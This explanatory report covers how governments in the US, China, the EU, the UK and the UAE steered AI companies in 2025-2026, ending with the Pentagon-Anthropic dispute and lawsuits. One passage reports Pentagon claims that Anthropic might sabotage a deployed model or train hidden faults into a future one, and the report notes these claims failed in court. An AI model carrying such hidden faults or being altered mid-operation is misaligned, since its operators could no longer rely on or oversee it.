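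The department showed the platform in public on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline. The audience watched a recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. It showed researchers using one login to reach models, laboratory data and simulation tools without a separate purchase for each. The same day, the department announced 278 awards worth $250 million to teams from 342 institutions. The largest was $60 million over three years for building nuclear facilities faster. More awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The awards suggest that the grant programme is functioning, but it is too early to tell whether science is moving faster.

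### Genesis and the Manhattan Project

Genesis has a far smaller budget than the Manhattan Project had. Even if Genesis spent in one year all the money that agencies and companies have committed, it would spend about $7.5 billion, or 6 percent of the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $7.5 billion every four days in 2026.

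Gil has substantial authority, but mainly within his own department. He directs 17 national laboratories and the work of 40,000 scientists, according to El País's *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). Some of the laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, grew out of the Manhattan Project. Unlike Leslie Groves, Gil has no first claim on scarce supplies, which for AI are chips and electricity. He has to persuade other agencies, companies and Congress.

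There is also much less secrecy. The department publishes its challenges and awards, and about 70 organisations have joined a public consortium. Some work is secret because the department's nuclear weapons agency handles classified AI development (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). The Pentagon also plans to use the platform.

The goals also differ. Groves had to produce a bomb, while the Energy Department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That target does not appear in the order, and there is no agreed way to measure it. In this respect Genesis looks more like the federal energy research of the 1970s, which also had many goals at once.

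### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Pentagon, which Trump had begun to call the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls them a "wartime-speed" agenda. The AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), is an acceleration mandate because it orders the department's own staff to deploy AI faster and sets deadlines.

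Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Biden's memorandum had allowed 30 days just for an initial check of a model for nuclear risks. Hegseth also started seven "pace-setting projects", including swarms, AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes, and a website that offers leading models to three million military and civilian staff. Each had to hold a first demonstration within six months. Officials could cut funding for exercises that made no meaningful use of AI.

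Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refused a request for data from the department's chief AI office had seven days to justify the refusal. These powers may matter more than the deadlines, since many of the Pentagon's rules on testing AI and on autonomous weapons are internal policy, which the board can waive if the memorandum is read literally. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

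The term with the greatest effect on companies required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add it. AI developers publish usage policies that forbid some legal uses, and Hegseth wanted models without such limits on lawful military work. Defense One (2026) explained that under the new language, AI would have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one.

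The case for this clause is that elected officials and the law should decide how the country fights, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool whose supplier may object during an operation. The case against it is that the law has barely begun to address what AI makes possible, such as combining legally purchased data into detailed records of millions of people, so a company's own limits may be the only ones that apply until Congress acts.

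Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth credited competition between small teams for America's lead in commercial AI and told the military to copy it. He also planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that companies were already investing. He did not ask for a single national project. The government could get the companies' best models quickly without merging them, provided they would sell on its terms.

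### The state as shareholder

In 2025 the government also began taking shares in companies it considered important to national security. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden had told agencies to use their existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies and related fields, but the Trump administration went much further.

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his investments in Chinese companies. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, about 17 percent below that day's market price of $24.80. The government paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel had expected to receive this money without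 giving up any shares. In exchange for the shares, the government also dropped its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits from them.

The government got no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy up to another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. The warrant would make selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, and it is the only part of the deal that directly protects the government's security interest in American chipmaking.

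The legal basis for the Intel stake is uncertain because the CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not expressly mention buying shares. Intel agreed to the exchange, unlike the steel companies whose mills Truman seized in 1952. But it is unclear how freely it agreed, since the president had just called for its chief executive to resign and his administration controlled the unpaid grants.

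Other deals used different laws and gave the government different rights:

| Company | What the government received in 2025 | Price | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | A golden share, with a veto over matters such as moving the headquarters or closing plants | None | Approval of a Japanese takeover under foreign-investment law |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | Preferred shares and a warrant, worth about 15 percent if converted in full | $400 million | Title III of the DPA |
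| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of its mining venture | A nominal sum | New terms for a federal loan |

In each of these cases, the federal government had something the company needed, such as a permit, a grant or a loan. The frontier AI companies raised their money privately, so officials had less to bargain with when Trump suggested in 2026 taking public stakes in them.

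### Whom these acts bind

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes Biden's order in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as one that mainly applies to the government. That is right for most of its text, but section 4.2 was still the only measure here that bound every leading developer:

| Act | Whom it binds | What an AI company must do |
|---|---|---|
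| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (revoked January 2025) | All developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Report |
| National security memorandum of 2024 (replaced June 2026) | Agencies | Nothing; testing is voluntary |
| Executive Order 14179 | Agencies | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan | Nobody until agencies or Congress act | Nothing |
| Genesis Mission | Agencies, and partners that sign agreements | Whatever it agreed to |
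| Pentagon AI strategy | Pentagon staff, and contractors through their contracts | Allow any lawful use if it wants the contract |
| Intel agreement | The government and Intel | Nothing |

None of these acts ordered a private company to develop AI faster. The orders to hurry went to the government's own staff, and the companies were already racing one another. In 2024 a developer had to report if it had trained a large model, whether or not it did business with Washington. By January 2026 the main federal demands came through contracts instead. A company could in principle refuse them and lose the government as a customer, a choice Anthropic tested within weeks.

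## 2017 to 2026: China and other governments

Chinese AI companies have fewer ways to refuse their government than American companies do, even though private founders and investors own most of China's leading developers. Officials can delay a product, undo a sale or stop an executive from leaving the country, even if the state owns no share of the business.

### From the bomb to "AI Plus"

Chinese leaders often cite the nuclear and space programmes of the 1950s and 1960s as proof that the state can master a technology quickly. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build an atomic bomb, but withdrew in 1959 and 1960. In 1962 the Communist Party put a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai in charge, which could draw on people, materials and factories from across the government. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first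 satellite in April 1970. The state didn't have to take over the factories and laboratories because it already owned them.

Chinese officials call this concentration of resources on one goal the "whole-nation system". President Xi Jinping's government has revived it as a "new whole-of-nation system", in which the state sets priorities and pays for some of the research, while companies do much of the work.

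The State Council's 2017 AI plan followed this pattern. The plan set a target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates. That November, the science ministry chose four companies to lead national projects: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The companies kept their owners and their other businesses.

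In August 2025, China's State Council called for adoption of AI-enabled devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 under "AI Plus", but it did not define how to measure adoption.

China's legislature adopted the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026. It is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, as DigiChina's *Forum* points out. News coverage emphasised its promise of "extraordinary measures", which MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) linked to AI and quantum technology. But in Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the "unconventional measures" are for chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains. The next section covers AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion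 in much calmer language, so the plan's strongest wording applies more to the technology AI runs on than to AI models.

### Permission to release a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after getting approval. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

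The assessment mainly covers a model's outputs. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses internally without offering it to the public. The government therefore controls public release within China but does not require an equivalent permit for training. In its five-year plan, it promises stronger registration and a system for managing AI risks over a model's whole life.

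### Shares, purchases and computing power

China's best-known golden shares came out of the regulation of online media. In 2016, the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). A fund connected to the internet regulator later took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. AsiaFundManagers reports that this director has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits. In January 2023, another state entity bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary, according to business records cited by the NZ Herald. People familiar with that deal said the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. In many such deals, the government's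 exact rights are unclear.

The Chinese state has also invested in an AI developer, DeepSeek. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from outside investors and its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) says Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The article adds that Reuters could not verify the details.

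These terms gave the state a privilege that Tencent, a much richer investor, did not get. But the state got a vote without a veto, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) concludes that the deal strengthened Liang's control. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round in October, worth nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

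Government procurement affects companies by changing demand for their products. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen assigned 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's model to tasks such as editing documents and directing residents' complaints to the right office. Agencies can use DeepSeek's models without paying the company because it publishes their weights, so chipmakers have more to gain from official buying. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips.

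The government also supplies computing power. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institution in Shenzhen, built a cluster of Huawei chips, and Huawei trained a language model on it in 2021. Later that year, Baidu used the same cluster and its own to train a model with 260 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Since 2022 a national programme has directed data centres to eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the central government's companies has also pressed them to invest more in computing. The new five-year plan adds feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters and a national system for monitoring and scheduling computing power. Such a system could let officials decide which developer gets scarce chips first.

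State construction of data centres has also produced waste. In 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments had built many data centres with chips that AI developers did not want, or in places that did not suit them.

### Party organisations

Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three party members work. In April 2018 regulators closed ByteDance's popular joke app for vulgar content. The next day the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen party work in the company and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

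Zhang's apology is good evidence that regulators can make a private company change its priorities within days. It is weaker evidence of the party branch's influence, because the regulators had already closed the app and could have closed others. A branch gives the party information and a way to pass on instructions, but outsiders rarely see what it tells managers about research.

### The Manus case and travel limits

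The clearest use of state power against an AI company began after Manus, which makes an AI agent, tried to leave China. After an American investment firm led a $75 million funding round in the company, Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March, regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to five people quoted in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw. Meta said the purchase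 had complied with the law. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

The commission relied on rules for reviewing foreign investment that took effect in 2021. The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk* reports that Chinese state media argued that Manus's links to Chinese technology, talent and data mattered more than where it was registered. Manus had no frontier model of its own and built its agent on other companies' models. If the government was willing to reverse the sale of such a company, it would almost certainly block an American purchase of DeepSeek.

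Officials also began to restrict travel by employees at other private companies. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. By September the limits extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry confirmed the May account. However, the exit bans on the Manus founders make both reports easier to believe.

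### Export controls on models

Chinese developers have won users abroad partly by publishing their models' weights. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of export controls. They would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November, but the requirement to register before exporting a listed technology took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Registration also covers handing control of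 a technology to a foreign owner, so a company in Manus's position would now face export rules as well as an investment review.

By ChinaTalk's reading, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 by the developer Moonshot.
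- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only to models trained on "important data", defined as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A developer of open models might avoid this rule by choosing its training data carefully, but could hardly avoid the broader one while remaining a leading developer.

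The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. It exempted technology already in the public domain and promised easier licensing for open-source work. The public-domain exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that the two companies had registered and gained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the report is right, the government used its new power to approve open release in these first cases and established that companies need its approval.

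### State instruments, or companies the state needs

Some American officials and analysts consider China's AI developers to be arms of the state already. The travel limits and the Manus order support this view, as does the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. A company that publicly fought such a demand in court would have little hope of winning.

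The Cairo Review argues that Beijing deliberately stops short of taking over AI companies. Chinese developers need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a takeover could drive those engineers away and slow the work. The essay cites policies on pay, job mobility and support for private firms as signs of this concern, including a 2025 law promoting the private economy. The five-year plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on national projects. These policies show what officials say they want, but the motive for not seizing companies is the essay's inference.

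DeepSeek's experience with Huawei is a better test because officials tried to influence a technical decision. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Training repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for that stage, which delayed the model. In April 2026 it released V4, which runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder. Officials could push a private company towards a national goal, but the company could change course when that didn't work.

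The Manus case also counts against the view that the state already runs these companies, because Manus closed its offices, moved abroad and completed a sale before anyone stopped it. The government may watch DeepSeek more closely, but the government's documented interventions mostly concern what leaves the country and what chatbots say to the public. Few show officials deciding what a laboratory researches. Officials may make such decisions privately, and the travel limits alone give them considerable power over the people who run the companies.

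Because of those limits, engineers who want an international career may leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

### Military use of private models

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan continues the move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes says emphasises AI, autonomous systems and networked information.

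China's armed forces use commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's technology, and found procurement notices from that year in which military units asked for DeepSeek models. But when a model's weights are published, military engineers can download and use them without the developer's help. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had already built a tool on Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had published, and Meta said it had not authorised this.

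The published evidence is much stronger for military use of the models than for active help from their developers. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, for supporting China's military modernisation, and the company disputed the basis for the decision. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding military and intelligence operations, but Reuters could not verify the claim. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military industry, which goes somewhat too far given the American allegations.

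The October 2026 draft would also ban exports of AI agents used for national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed ban suggests that officials expect such agents to become important, but it does not show who makes them.

### Does Beijing pursue AGI?

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" once in its chapter on computing, at the end of a sentence about several kinds of AI. It also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a list of brain research projects. Neither passage sets a deadline or budget. But the plan devotes a whole chapter to spreading digital technology and AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology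 Push* also concludes that Beijing favours wide deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI, in the sense of human-level AI, or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The party's leadership may have meant either when it used the term in April 2023 in a call for attention to the technology. Some state bodies clearly mean human-level AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for example, which the city and national governments support, has worked on it since 2020.

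Liang told investors that he puts DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI ahead of short-term profit, and the state's AI fund bought a stake anyway. The government is therefore backing one company's attempt to build AGI, which is much less than the national race that American advocates of a Manhattan Project described. A secret programme remains possible, but a large one would need chips that China has struggled to obtain.

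### The European Union

The European Union's main worry is dependence on American companies. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Companies and governments would share the cost, and businesses and researchers could use the machines.

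The fund is worth about 3 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's need to rent computers from American cloud companies but would probably still run on American chips.

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want a shared research centre like the physics laboratory that European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. A network of European AI researchers proposed one in 2018. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The European Commission has started with a much smaller pilot called RAISE, launched in November 2025 with €107 million to give scientists computing power, data and training in AI. RAISE is a research programme, so it gives the EU no new control over the companies that build frontier models.

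### The United Kingdom

Britain's programme is mostly industrial policy, with some concern about foreign suppliers. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and a unit to support British companies in important parts of the AI industry. In June the government set aside up to £500 million for the unit, called the Sovereign AI Unit. In July it opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

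In November 2025 the British government offered to spend up to £100 million as an early customer for British AI chips, which works like the purchase promises in the American Defense Production Act. But the government's use of "sovereign" doesn't rule out relying on foreign companies. American technology companies had pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain that September, about 60 times the unit's budget, and the government welcomed it as part of the same strategy.

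### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to provide income as the world uses less oil. Ownership is less of an obstacle to government control there because people close to the state already run the main companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both the AI company G42 and MGX, an investment company Abu Dhabi created in 2024.

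The Emirates depend on the United States for chips, and the US government has used this dependence to set conditions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two countries announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about two-thirds of what Berg and Ho's national project would need. Its chips still required American export licences. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for G42, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

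## February to September 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a much better chance of resisting its government in court than a Chinese developer would have. It refused a Pentagon demand and sued twice after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded it from defense work. It won the first case and lost the second, and in November 2026 it was still trying to overturn the loss.

### The contract and its two exclusions

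American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

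Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's website for AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required that wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early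 March.

Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until Congress acted. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

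### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defense systems, and so shut it out of defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

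Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply the computing power Anthropic runs on, are Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact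 with Legal System* that the order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from that computing power.

Agencies began removing Claude the same day. But Michael kept negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal designation that day.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within a day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and contained more safeguards than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

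Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording of OpenAI's limits may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties them to existing laws and Pentagon policies. If a Pentagon policy required a person to approve each strike and Hegseth withdrew it, a contractual limit that depended on that policy would disappear too. Anthropic's exclusions would stay in force until Anthropic agreed to change them. The Pentagon may therefore have accepted OpenAI's limits because it could change them itself. If OpenAI's limits were as firm as Anthropic's, the government would have to explain why it banned Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI.

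In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic.

### The government's case

Hegseth objected partly on democratic grounds, because a company that can rule out a lawful use takes part in decisions that belong to elected officials. The objection applies even if Anthropic's two exclusions are wise, because another supplier might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally.

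The government also argued that it could not rely on Claude in an operation. In a four-page memo on 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model partway through an operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the ban, however, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

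Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

The claim about sabotage during an operation failed in the litigation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might train hidden faults into a future model. Tests could miss such a fault, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models, and said the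 difference was its lack of trust in the company.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier. They justify a ban covering the housing regulator and the Treasury much less well.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on it. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein examined what the act might allow, which depends on whether the government wanted faster service, different terms or a different model.

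The Pentagon could have demanded priority access, which would have required Anthropic to process its requests before other customers' requests. The government regularly uses this power for software and computer services. Anthropic might have argued about delivery dates, but would almost certainly have lost a challenge to the order itself. Priority access would have achieved little, however, because the Pentagon already had Claude and the dispute was over how the military could use it.

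A demand for the same model without the usage limits would have been a closer case. The government could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale for an existing product, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same. It could also cite the act's allocation power, which is broadly worded ("upon such conditions"). Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them, so the government would be demanding a product that Anthropic does not make. It could also reject a priority order because the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department removed the right to refuse on that ground.

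Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein believes the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government, which probably had a slightly better chance of winning.

Changing the contract would not have removed refusals that Claude had learned in training, so the government would have had to order Anthropic to retrain the model. It could have cited the act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, finds no clear authority in the act for ordering one, and the major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion. Anthropic would probably have won this case. Engineers could also have resigned instead of doing the work.

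The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The better-known case involved a phone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI dropped its request after finding another way to unlock it. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA because Congress wrote that act to compel production, but judges might still hesitate to make a company undo protections it had deliberately built into its product.

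Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a developer's training choices resemble an editor's choices about what to publish, the order would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A refusal to help select a target looks more like a product feature than an opinion, which weakens Anthropic's argument. But a model also answers questions about war and surveillance, and retraining could change those answers.

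Because disobeying a DPA order is a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary order. Baker has observed that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because they might have a legal power. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused two days later.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth instead used two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and section 4713 of title 41. Their definitions of supply-chain risk are similar, but the differences decided the two lawsuits:

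| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | National Defense Authorization Act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
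| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Before excluding a supplier under either law, the defense secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. It does not require him to warn the supplier. The 2018 act normally gives a supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth acted immediately, citing an urgent national security interest.

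Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of these powers, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. They knew of no American company the government had designated. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Congress passed a separate law to exclude firms that merely used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

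### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. She ruled against all three in her final decision of 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years and suggested that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael complained in his memo about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". These statements support Lin's conclusion better than the timing of the ban, which is weaker evidence than she suggests. The ban came the day after Amodei's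 statement, but that was also the day of Hegseth's deadline, so the ban could equally have been a response to Anthropic's refusal.

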